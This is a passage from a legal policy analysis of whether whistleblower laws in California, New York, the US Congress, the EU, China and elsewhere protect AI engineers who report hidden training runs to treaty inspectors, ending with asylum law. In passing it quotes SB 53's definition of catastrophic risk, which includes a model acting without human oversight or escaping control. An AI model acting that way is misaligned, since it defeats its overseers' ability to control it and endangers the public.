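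Section 1513(e) of the US federal criminal code, part of Sarbanes-Oxley, makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The section expressly applies outside the United States. It could cover a manager in London who fires an employee for talking to the FBI, but not for talking to an inspection body. Prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, and the section does not give employees compensation or their job back.

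A law for AI workers could combine these approaches. It could cover employees of a company's foreign subsidiaries and contractors whatever their citizenship, make an exception for conflicts with local law, and let workers claim money from the parent company at home instead of reinstatement abroad. This would answer most of the sovereignty objection, because no court would have to supervise a foreign workplace. But the exception for local law would need limits, or a state could defeat the protection by making the report illegal.

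Even such a law would probably not help the engineer in the invented case. State B could make its own companies pay for retaliation anywhere, but the engineer's laboratory belongs to State A. Unless the laboratory has property or business in State B, a judgment from State B's courts would be very hard to collect.

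## Whether AI whistleblower laws cover reports to foreign or international bodies

Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts with financial fraud in mind. More recently, lawmakers in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have adopted or proposed rules for people who work on AI. These rules differ in who may report, what they may report, who may receive the report and what a worker can claim after retaliation. For an engineer who writes to a treaty's inspection body, the requirement that the report go to an approved recipient is usually the hardest to meet.

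### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It regulates "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

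The act's main protection is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this group could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. Contractors are not covered.

Covered employees may report violations of the state's frontier AI rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escape control. Lawful federal government activity does not count.

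The act's text on FindLaw lists the recipients of protected reports as the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that "federal authority" may not include a member of Congress, and that "attorney general" could mean the California or U.S. attorney general, but no reading of the list includes a foreign regulator. The act's ban on contracts that restrict reporting covers only reports to the same recipients, so it does not void a confidentiality clause that forbids reports to an inspection body.

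Employees who qualify have strong procedural protections. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also issue an injunction while the case continues, and must consider how the retaliation might deter other employees. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a large AI company.

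California's older general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, gives the engineer a better argument. It covers all employees who report violations of state or federal law to "a government or law enforcement agency", without specifying whose government. It also protects people who give information to a "public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", which could include an inspection body that has opened a case. California's Supreme Court read the section broadly in 2023, holding that it protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation. But the legislature probably had American agencies in mind, and reporting a treaty breach that violates no state or federal law would not qualify.

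### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported that an earlier version of the bill included protections for employees. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such protections and creates no right for individuals to sue.

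The act lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's financial services department, which may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities". The phrase is not limited to American entities, so a report could in principle reach a foreign regulator without the employee sending anything abroad. Before sharing a report, the office may consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. An undeclared training run is not a critical safety incident, a category meant for events such as a loss of control that injures someone.

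In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says her office wanted information about violations of state or federal law and did not name any company. James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

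James's invitation provides no legal protection itself, so a worker who accepts it has to rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. Section 740 is broader than SB 53 in some respects. It covers independent contractors and protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Threatening to contact immigration authorities counts as retaliation, which helps workers on visas.

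Employees must normally try to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, unless they reasonably believe that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. The engineer could use that exception. The definition of "public body" is a bigger obstacle, because it lists only federal, state and local institutions.

### The proposals in Congress

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, in May 2025. wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to a Senate committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026)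 called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Both versions were still pending in August 2026, and it is unclear what had happened to them by early December.

S. 1792 protects current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay, and compensation. No employment contract can waive them.

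A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, was also still a draft in August. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, it would offer similar remedies, but only for "lawfully" reporting a violation of federal AI law. The summary does not list who may receive these reports.

The draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development, for three years. This would likely include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, while both states' general whistleblower laws should remain in force. A Californian could then lose protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that involved no violation of law, and the federal draft would not replace that protection.

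### "A regulatory or law enforcement agency"

S. 1792 includes "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" among the recipients of protected reports. The bill does not require the agency to be American, so a worker could argue that it covers reports to the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI rules.

The wording of S. 1792 supports this argument. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency", and the bill uses almost the same phrase without "Federal". American trade secret law also lists federal, state and local officials when it grants immunity, which shows that Congress can restrict recipients explicitly when it wants to. The bill separately covers "the appropriate regulatory official", which suggests that the phrase about agencies means something wider.

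The company would reply that a word should be read in light of the words around it. The other outside recipients are the Attorney General, members of Congress and congressional committees, all of them American. Reports of legal violations must concern federal law, which foreign agencies do not enforce. The drafters may have dropped "Federal" only to include state agencies. The company could also cite the presumption that American statutes do not apply abroad, and *Small v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court read "any court" to mean only American courts.

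That presumption is the weakest part of the reply. If a California company fires a California employee, the law would be regulating an American job wherever the report went. But a court would probably still choose the narrower reading, because nothing in the bill suggests that Congress considered foreign recipients. The bill's supporters do not seem to have considered them either. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose a long list of amendments, including protection for outside evaluators and temporary permission for visa holders to stay in the country. They recommend adding state regulators to the list of recipients, but not foreign or international bodies.

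A treaty body is a harder case than the AI Office because it checks whether states comply with the treaty, and may have no power to regulate a company or enforce a law against one. The engineer would have to persuade a court that inspection is a kind of regulation. Courts also treat a statute's list of protected recipients as complete. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper, because the press was not on the act's list.

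### "Any lawful act"

Even when the recipient is approved, S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank contain the same condition. If sending the logs violated the Espionage Act or export controls, the laboratory could argue that the engineer had no protection, even if no prosecutor brought charges. The Labor Department or a civil court might then have to decide whether the report was a crime to settle the dismissal dispute.

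The engineer could argue that "lawful" refers to how someone obtains and delivers information, and rules out methods such as hacking. The bill partly supports this reading because it forbids contracts from waiving its protections, so breaking a confidentiality agreement should not make a report unlawful. But it has no similar rule for secrecy statutes.

The condition is also harder to meet because immunity under trade secret law does not cover disclosures to foreign inspectors. A court could accept that the inspection body was an "agency" and still find the disclosure unlawful because the logs contained trade secrets.

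Congress has used narrower wording elsewhere. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, does not protect public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law" or that reveal information an executive order requires officials to keep secret. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a ban in an agency's regulations does not count as a prohibition "by law," so an air marshal who had told a journalist about planned cuts to security on flights kept his protection. Similar wording in S. 1792 would give a company less room to search for some rule that the whistleblower had broken.

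### Foreign acquisition as a danger to report

S. 1792 defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a lapse that could allow someone, "including a foreign entity", to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer who sent model weights to inspectors abroad might therefore create such a vulnerability. The bill would protect a colleague who reported the transfer to the FBI, but it might not protect the engineer.

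A company could cite this definition as evidence that Congress did not want AI workers sending material to foreign bodies. The argument is strong for model weights but much weaker for scheduling logs or a spoken account, because the definition concerns AI systems themselves, not every record about them. The law can also consistently protect both people who warn of theft and people who reveal a hidden training run, provided it distinguishes between evidence and the technology itself.

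### The European Union

Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the Act. The extension took effect on August 2, 2026. National laws may take longer to reflect it, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch, and its coverage of risks from models used only inside a company remains uncertain.

The directive protects a wider group than any of the American laws, including job applicants, suppliers, shareholders, volunteers, and colleagues and relatives who may suffer for someone else's report. The reporter needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. The employer must then show that any harmful treatment had another cause.

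People may report to their employer, to authorities that each member state designates, or to EU bodies, and they do not have to go to the employer first. Koivula and Koch expect national authorities to offer the strongest protection for AI Act reports. The scheme provides no channel for reports to a non-EU government or an international inspectorate.

Public disclosure is protected only in certain circumstances. A person may go public after reporting to an authority if nobody has taken appropriate action, usually within three months. They may go public at once if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if an external report would risk retaliation or reach an authority that is colluding with the violator. This last exception fits the engineer, whose government made the false declaration.

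The EU Whistleblower Directive defines "public disclosure" as making information publicly available, which a confidential email to inspectors does not do. Read literally, the directive could protect an engineer who gave evidence of an AI Act violation to a newspaper but not one who sent it confidentially to a treaty body. A court might sensibly reason that someone allowed to tell the public may also tell inspectors, but the directive does not provide for this.

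Two exclusions limit the directive further. Article 3 leaves national laws on classified information in force, so official secrets laws would still apply to a secret military run. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For other records, the directive gives whistleblowers more protection than the American bill, S. 1792, which requires the report to be lawful already. Under the directive, a person who reasonably believed that a protected report was necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for making it, even under trade secret law.

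### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel for people with a professional connection to AI model providers. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office promises to acknowledge each report within seven working days and give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

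Since August 2, 2026, the office that receives these reports has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco, employed under California law, learns that the company gave the AI Office false test results. The researcher reports this through the AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and the company finds out and dismisses them. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that people outside the EU can use the channel, but the EU's whistleblower directive does not protect this researcher's job. Citizenship makes no difference, but according to Koivula and Koch, a colleague in the same office with an EU employment contract would be covered.

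SB 53 does not protect the researcher, because the AI Office is not on its list of recipients. Section 1102.5 might, if "a government or law enforcement agency" includes European ones, but the researcher would also need a violation of American law. If the company had also published the false results in California, the researcher could reasonably argue that it had violated SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

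A more cautious researcher would report to California's attorney general first and the AI Office second. The company could then claim that it dismissed the researcher only for the European report. SB 53 requires "legitimate, independent reasons" for a dismissal, and the researcher could argue that a second report of the same facts is not independent of the first, but no court has ruled on that argument. If the company is publicly traded and misled its shareholders, a report to the SEC might provide further protection.

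The researcher's main safeguard is therefore anonymity. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that three staff members receive all reports and need the person's consent before passing identifying information to third parties. AIWI advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so it is not neutral, but it acknowledges it cannot verify how well these protections work in practice. A company may also recognize a source from details that only a few people knew.

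The directive has the same gap. A researcher in Berlin who reported only to California's attorney general would have reported to an authority it does not recognize.

### The engineer's report under each law

The last column of the table assumes that the engineer reports only to the treaty's inspection body.

| Law or proposal | Who may report | About what | To whom | Remedy | Report to the inspection body |
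|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for safety-incident risks | Catastrophic risks; violations of frontier AI rules | Attorney general, federal authority, certain people in the company | Injunction, damages, legal fees | Not covered |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of state or federal law | Government or law enforcement agency, investigating public body, certain people in the company | Injunction, damages, legal fees | Arguable |
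| New York, RAISE Act | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | State office | None for the reporter | Not covered |
| New York, section 740 | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisor; federal, state and local bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, possible punitive damages | Not covered |
| S. 1792 and the defence bill amendment | Employees and contractors | Federal violations; dangers with no proper response; security lapses | "Regulatory or law enforcement agency", Congress, certain people in the company | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Arguable, if the report is lawful |
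| Great American AI Act draft | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal AI law | Not given in the official summary | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Anyone with a relevant work connection | Violations of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies; the public in some cases | Reinstatement, back pay | Not covered |

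SB 53 may not protect the engineer even if the report goes to an eligible recipient. Someone who finds logs while clearing out old storage may not be a "covered employee" under the law. The logs record the size of the run but not what the model can do, so they do not establish a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also excludes the run altogether if the federal government lawfully directed it.

Under S. 1792, the engineer would have to show that the treaty breach also violated federal law, or that someone had failed to respond appropriately to a danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words about an appropriate response because an employer could point to almost any response, however superficial. The engineer's laboratory, for example, could say that government officials had supervised the run.

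In an EU country, the engineer might do better to report to the AI Office instead. The AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. If the hidden run produced such a model for the European market, failure to notify would be a violation that the engineer could safely report. The inspection body would still learn of the run only if the office had the authority to forward the evidence and chose to do so.

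The American laws and proposals in the table restrict employers but give no defence against prosecution. The directive's exemption from liability is broader but does not cover classified information. None of them would stop State A from charging the engineer with disclosing a state secret.

### A one-sentence amendment

Adding "or an international body" to the recipients in S. 1792 would leave two problems, because the treaty breach might not violate federal law and the report might not be a "lawful act". One sentence could deal with both:

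"For the purposes of this section, a confidential report to a treaty's inspection body is a protected lawful act if the United States is a party to the treaty and the report concerns a reasonably suspected breach of it."

This would prevent a laboratory from firing the engineer over the report. The engineer could still be prosecuted under the Espionage Act or sued over trade secrets unless those laws had exceptions for such reports. The EU could copy Article 87 and extend the directive to reports of treaty violations, with the inspection body as a recognized recipient. The rules on classified information would need a separate change.

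California could amend its own law, but that would carry more legal risk. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with federal foreign policy. A state law encouraging reports about the federal government's treaty violations could face a similar challenge.

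Security officials would object, as they would to a standing export licence, that an inspector might work for a rival state. The word "confidential" does not resolve this, since a secret transfer to such an inspector could also be confidential. Explicitly excluding model weights and chip designs would make the sentence longer, but the sentence would still protect the evidence the engineer has.

Companies would prefer a domestic report first, so that they or a regulator could correct a mistake before it became an international dispute. New York's section 740 shows how a law can require this but make exceptions for likely concealment. The exceptions would need to cover concealment by the government as well as by the employer, because an American regulator might be responsible for the false declaration.

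Some supporters of S. 1792 might also fear that expressly naming treaty bodies would imply that reports to other foreign recipients are not protected, which would weaken the argument for protecting reports to the EU AI Office. A clause preserving other protected reports would reduce that risk. The political damage may be harder to avoid, because opponents could portray a bipartisan employment bill as permission to inform on the United States. Since no AI treaty with inspections exists yet, it may be wiser to pass S. 1792 first and put the reference to treaty bodies in the statute that implements a future treaty.

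## Reporting from inside authoritarian states

Arguments about approved recipients and "lawful" acts help only if an independent judge will hear them. An engineer in an authoritarian state can't count on that, and the government may be able to block the report without going to court. China is the most important case because its laboratories build frontier AI, the most capable models of the time. Suppose that State A is China and the engineer works for a private laboratory in Hangzhou.

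### What Chinese law offers

Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to criticize any state organ or official and to report their violations of law, and it forbids retaliation. But reports must go to "relevant state organs", and Chinese courts don't strike down government acts for violating the constitution. Under the Criminal Law, officials who abuse their power to retaliate against people who report or criticize face up to seven years in prison.

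In a September 2019 document on regulating business, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system of "whistleblowers" and internal reporters, with large rewards and strict protection for people who reveal serious violations or major hidden risks. Under measures from 2021, market regulators can pay up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for reports of major violations such as unsafe food or medicines, and must keep the reporter's identity confidential. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let users report illegal services to the authorities.

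These rules could help an employee whose company had hidden a dangerous model from Beijing, but they don't protect one who tells foreigners that Beijing itself has hidden such a model. Telling foreigners could be a crime under the secrecy laws. Since 2022 the Ministry of State Security has also offered rewards of 100,000 yuan or more for especially valuable reports of threats to national security, so a colleague who noticed the employee copying logs could be paid for reporting it.

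### Li Wenliang's warning

On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people from a local seafood market had SARS, and asked them not to spread the message. He did not contact foreigners or the press, but screenshots soon circulated online. On January 3 the police made him sign a letter that accused him of making untrue statements and disturbing public order. Li went back to work, caught the virus and died on February 7, aged 33.

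Ai Fen, who ran the hospital's emergency department, had used the internal channel. She later told a Chinese magazine that she had alerted the hospital's public health office and that hospital officials then reprimanded her for spreading rumours. Censors removed the interview.

After Li's death caused an outcry, China's National Supervisory Commission sent investigators to Wuhan. They found in March that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew the letter, apologized to Li's family and disciplined two officers. The government later named Li a martyr. So the system can correct itself, but here it did so only after Li had died and the danger was obvious. Only the local police took the blame. An engineer who reported a run that the central government had hidden would have no higher authority to appeal to.

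Li also mistakenly called the disease SARS, when it was a new disease related to SARS. A standard that protected only true reports would have let the police punish him even though his warning was right about everything important.

### Exit bans and travel approval

A government can prevent many reports without prosecuting anyone by stopping people from leaving the country. China has long required people whose jobs involve state secrets to get approval before going abroad, and it restricts their travel for a time after they leave those jobs. It has since extended similar limits to people who work at private AI companies.

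In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and say whom they had met after returning. The Information reported that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, was holding some employees' passports. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to seize a passport illegally, but an engineer who demanded theirs back would attract attention.

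By May 2026, Chinese agencies were requiring some researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval for travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September, the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the families of everyone under travel limits need approval.

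The founders of Manus, an AI start-up based in Singapore with Chinese roots, faced an outright travel ban. In March 2026 news reports said that China had stopped the company's chief executive from leaving while officials examined its $2 billion sale to Meta. In April China ordered the parties to undo the sale. In August Beijing was planning to lift the ban now that Manus had cancelled the deal, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). The chief executive had told staff that he expected to return to Singapore soon, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. The timing suggests that the ban served as leverage over the sale, and a government could use a travel ban in the same way to make an engineer withdraw a report.

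Article 4 of a regulation in force since September 15, 2026, provides a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one on Manus's chief executive, according to CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese export control centre. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the article lets government departments bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for these bans. People who endanger national security while abroad can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return.

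The authorities must normally give the person written reasons for an exit ban and explain how to contest it, but they can withhold notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. An engineer who spoke to inspectors at a conference in Geneva and then flew home might learn of the ban only at the airport, when trying to leave again.

Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that China defines national security so broadly that people could easily lose even these basic protections, according to AsiaOne's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator replied that the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will not know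 how China uses the rules until there are cases.

宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读*, a Chinese law firm's commentary, that the regulation does not introduce a general requirement for approval to leave. The reported approval system for AI staff must therefore have some other basis. Agencies have been telling the affected people about it directly, which makes it hard for an engineer to find out the exact rule, let alone challenge it.

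### Phones and relatives

The same regulation lets immigration officers ask travellers for electronic data when checking their identities and reasons for travel. Under rules from 2024, state security officers can also inspect the phones and computers of people they suspect of threatening national security. Chinese phone numbers are registered to real names, and messaging companies must cooperate with the authorities. An engineer who photographed the logs and crossed the border with them would therefore take a considerable risk.

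Even an engineer who gets out safely usually leaves relatives behind. In 2018 China stopped two young Americans, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving after a family visit. Their father, a former bank executive, was wanted in China for fraud, and the siblings said the authorities were using them to make him return. They could not leave until 2021. Also in 2018, several Washington-based journalists who had reported on detention camps in the Xinjiang region said China had detained dozens of their relatives. Gulchehra Hoja of Radio Free Asia counted more than 20 in her family.

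States can put pressure on a whistleblower's relatives without detaining them. A brother may lose a promotion or a parent may get a visit from the police, and neither leaves much evidence for a treaty body to examine. The September travel limits add to this pressure because an executive whose spouse and children need permission to travel can't easily move them to safety before reporting.

### Russia and Saudi Arabia

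Russian law also allows the state to bar people who have had access to highly classified information from going abroad for five years, and a commission can extend the ban to ten. Since December 2023, people under such bans have had five days to hand in their passports. A Russian engineer who resigned in order to report from abroad might therefore be unable to leave until the evidence was useless.

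Saudi Arabia, which is investing heavily in AI, passed a law in 2024 to protect whistleblowers, witnesses and victims. Like the Chinese rules, it protects people who help the state's own authorities. The case of Saad Aljabri, a former senior intelligence official who fled to Canada, shows what can happen to the family of someone the state regards as an enemy. The authorities stopped two of his children, Omar and Sarah, from leaving the country in 2017, arrested them in 2020 and imprisoned them after a secret trial. Their family says the purpose was to force Aljabri to return.

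Many engineers in Saudi Arabia are foreigners, and until 2021 most foreign workers needed their employer's permission to leave the country. Employers have also often kept workers' passports, although this is illegal.

### What each remedy needs from the state

In their study of verification, Scher and Thiergart assume that there is strong political will for an agreement, but that well-resourced states may try to cheat. A cheating state may still appear to cooperate while quietly withdrawing the help that a program needs.

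A reporting channel built to withstand surveillance would still require the engineer to use a phone and a network that State A can monitor, although it seems to need the least help because the inspection body can run it from abroad. Merely having a special app may also look suspicious. The CIA's experience suggests how hard it is to protect such a channel, and a treaty body would have less money and experience than the agency. In 2017 The New York Times reported that China had killed at least a dozen of the CIA's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. American investigators disagreed over whether a traitor or a flaw in the system for contacting sources was to blame.

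A safer channel would hide the report among messages that look the same. Every employee at a covered laboratory could have a terminal that sent the inspectors an encrypted message of the same length each week, nearly always blank. An observer could not tell which message contained a report. But the design works only if State A allows the terminals and does not tamper with them.

Baker and colleagues propose regular meetings with inspectors, which avoid the network altogether but need the state's consent. Staff can also reveal a violation unintentionally in interviews, because a group may struggle to tell the same lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors, which governments could abuse. The state can still coach its staff, or leave the few people who know about the run off the list of employees. Inspectors would at least see the state refuse to let a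 particular person attend, whereas they might never learn that it had blocked an email.

A treaty right to travel abroad would let the engineer speak outside State A's territory. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights recognizes a right to leave one's country but allows limits to protect national security. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has not joined. A new treaty could remove the security exception for staff on an agreed list and require each laboratory to send a randomly chosen group to a scientific exchange every year. This would still depend on State A returning their passports and letting them leave. State A might also send minders with them or keep their children at home.

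A travel right would therefore have to cover close relatives, so they could accompany the engineer. The draft AI treaty's ban on retaliation already extends to family members, but subtle pressure would still be hard to prove. A treaty could partly solve this by letting relatives of listed staff meet a foreign consul regularly. If State A cancelled a meeting or a relative disappeared, other parties would notice. Governments would probably find this very intrusive, and some families would not want the attention.

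Once the engineer has left the country, they can report without State A's cooperation. These reports would probably be the most detailed, since the engineer could speak freely for days. But the information would be older, and inspectors might have only the engineer's memory if carrying documents through the airport was too dangerous. State A can also respond by letting fewer people leave. Former employees who already live abroad are therefore a valuable source, and the inspection body could contact them without State A's permission.

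### Whether protection on paper is worth having

Sceptics argue that a clause protecting whistleblowers is useless where judges answer to the government. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of China's Supreme People's Court, publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. The Communist Party oversees the courts, which acquit well under 1% of criminal defendants. If party leaders wanted to convict an engineer who had reported a violation, a Chinese judge would be very unlikely to acquit because of a treaty. The clause could even do harm if the engineer took a risk because of it.

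One reply is that the clause is meant mainly for other governments, which can impose consequences for the arrest. The Soviet Union's treatment of Jews who wanted to emigrate partly supports this view. About 35,000 left in 1973. After the US Congress tied trade benefits to free emigration, Moscow rejected the resulting trade deal, and the number fell to about 13,000 in 1975. It rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Moscow wanted the US Senate to approve an arms control treaty. Historians disagree about the causes, but the figures suggest that an authoritarian government may relax control over its citizens when it wants something and may tighten it when it feels publicly coerced. Quiet pressure from a treaty partner might therefore help the engineer more than automatic sanctions would.

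Another reply is that even a small chance of a report can deter a violation. If each of *n* people who know about a hidden run has an independent chance *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each of the 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 had a 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 76%. For a team of 20, it would be under 10%.

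Assuming that insiders decide independently whether to report overstates the chance that someone will. A state would choose loyal people, and the arrest of one reporter would frighten all the others. But choosing a small team and watching it closely also slows the work and excludes talented people, so the threat of a report hinders a violation even if nobody reports it. Automation weakens this effect. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require AI systems that do engineering work to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would also know about the violation.

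Such deterrence makes leaks less likely in China than in a more open society like the United States, so a treaty that relies on insiders would expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones. American negotiators might reasonably refuse to treat a lack of reports from Chinese laboratories as evidence of compliance, and insist on technical checks as well.

### Prosecutions in democracies

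Democracies also imprison people who disclose official wrongdoing. In May 2024 an Australian court sentenced David McBride, a former army lawyer, to five years and eight months for taking classified documents and giving them to journalists, who reported alleged unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. McBride pleaded guilty after the court ruled that he could not argue that his duty to the public justified the disclosure. Democracies restrict travel too, though less severely. Americans with security clearances generally have to report personal trips abroad in advance.

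Much of the difference lies in the circumstances around the prosecution. McBride had his own lawyers, supporters campaigned for him openly, newspapers criticized the case, and his relatives could leave the country. An engineer in China could expect few of these protections and might never reach trial. A treaty clause against punishing people who report violations would therefore require legal changes in Australia and the United States as well as China, and China would have good reason to ask whether the other two had changed their laws before it agreed to change its own.

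## Asylum for whistleblowers

A whistleblower who flees their country needs another government to let them stay, and that government may well punish its own citizens for similar disclosures. The main law on asylum is the 1951 Refugee Convention, which most countries have joined directly or through its 1967 protocol. It protects people from persecution for who they are or what they believe. Whistleblowers are in danger because of something they did, so they usually have to show that their report expressed a political opinion.

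### The refugee definition

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution and cannot or, because of that fear, will not rely on that country's protection. The persecution must be for one of five reasons: race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group, or political opinion.

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, explains these elements in a handbook for officials who decide claims. The handbook allows no exception to the rule that the person must be abroad, so an engineer whom State A stops at the airport is not a refugee, however great the danger. But the danger may arise after departure. An engineer who speaks to inspectors at a conference in Geneva and then hears that police have searched their home can apply as a refugee *sur place*, someone who became a refugee while abroad. A person who left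 without official permission can still qualify. If State A punishes illegal departure severely, the penalty can itself justify recognition as a refugee, provided the person left for one of the five reasons.

A fear is well-founded if the person is really afraid and the facts support it. The engineer doesn't have to wait for an arrest, and what happened to colleagues or relatives counts as evidence. However, State A must know about the report or be likely to find out. This makes the danger harder to prove abroad for an engineer who stayed safe at home by reporting anonymously. The inspection body could help by confidentially confirming to the asylum authorities that it received the report and explaining how State A might trace it.

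Persecution has no agreed definition, but UNHCR always counts a threat to someone's life or freedom as persecution if one of the convention's five reasons lies behind it. Losing one job normally would not amount to persecution, but a state preventing a whistleblower from working anywhere might.

### How exposing corruption became a political opinion

The leading cases come from American and Canadian courts and concern corruption. Dionesio Grava, a customs police officer in the Philippines, exposed smuggling by his superiors three times and testified against one of them against orders. He then received death threats, and someone slashed his tyres and poisoned his dog and pet monkey. The US Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, regarded this as personal retaliation.

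In *Grava v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2000), Judge Sidney Thomas wrote for the Ninth Circuit that a whistleblower does not need to espouse a political theory. When corruption is "inextricably intertwined with governmental operation", exposing it is necessarily political. The test is whether the person challenged a governing institution or only a few individuals whose corruption was out of the ordinary.

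In 1995, Alexander Klinko, an importer in Ukraine, and five other businessmen filed a formal complaint about widespread corruption among officials. He was then beaten and threatened, and his property was damaged. Canada's refugee board accepted that this was persecution, but held that his opinion was not political because Ukraine opposed corruption and had convicted 9,000 officials in 1996. It also refused to treat the six men as a social group, since their persecutors had targeted them as individuals.

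In *Klinko v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2000), the Federal Court of Appeal rejected the board's view of political opinion. It held that an opinion is political if it concerns any matter in which the machinery of state "may be engaged", even if the government agrees with it. This helps an engineer whose government publicly praises a treaty while secretly breaking it.

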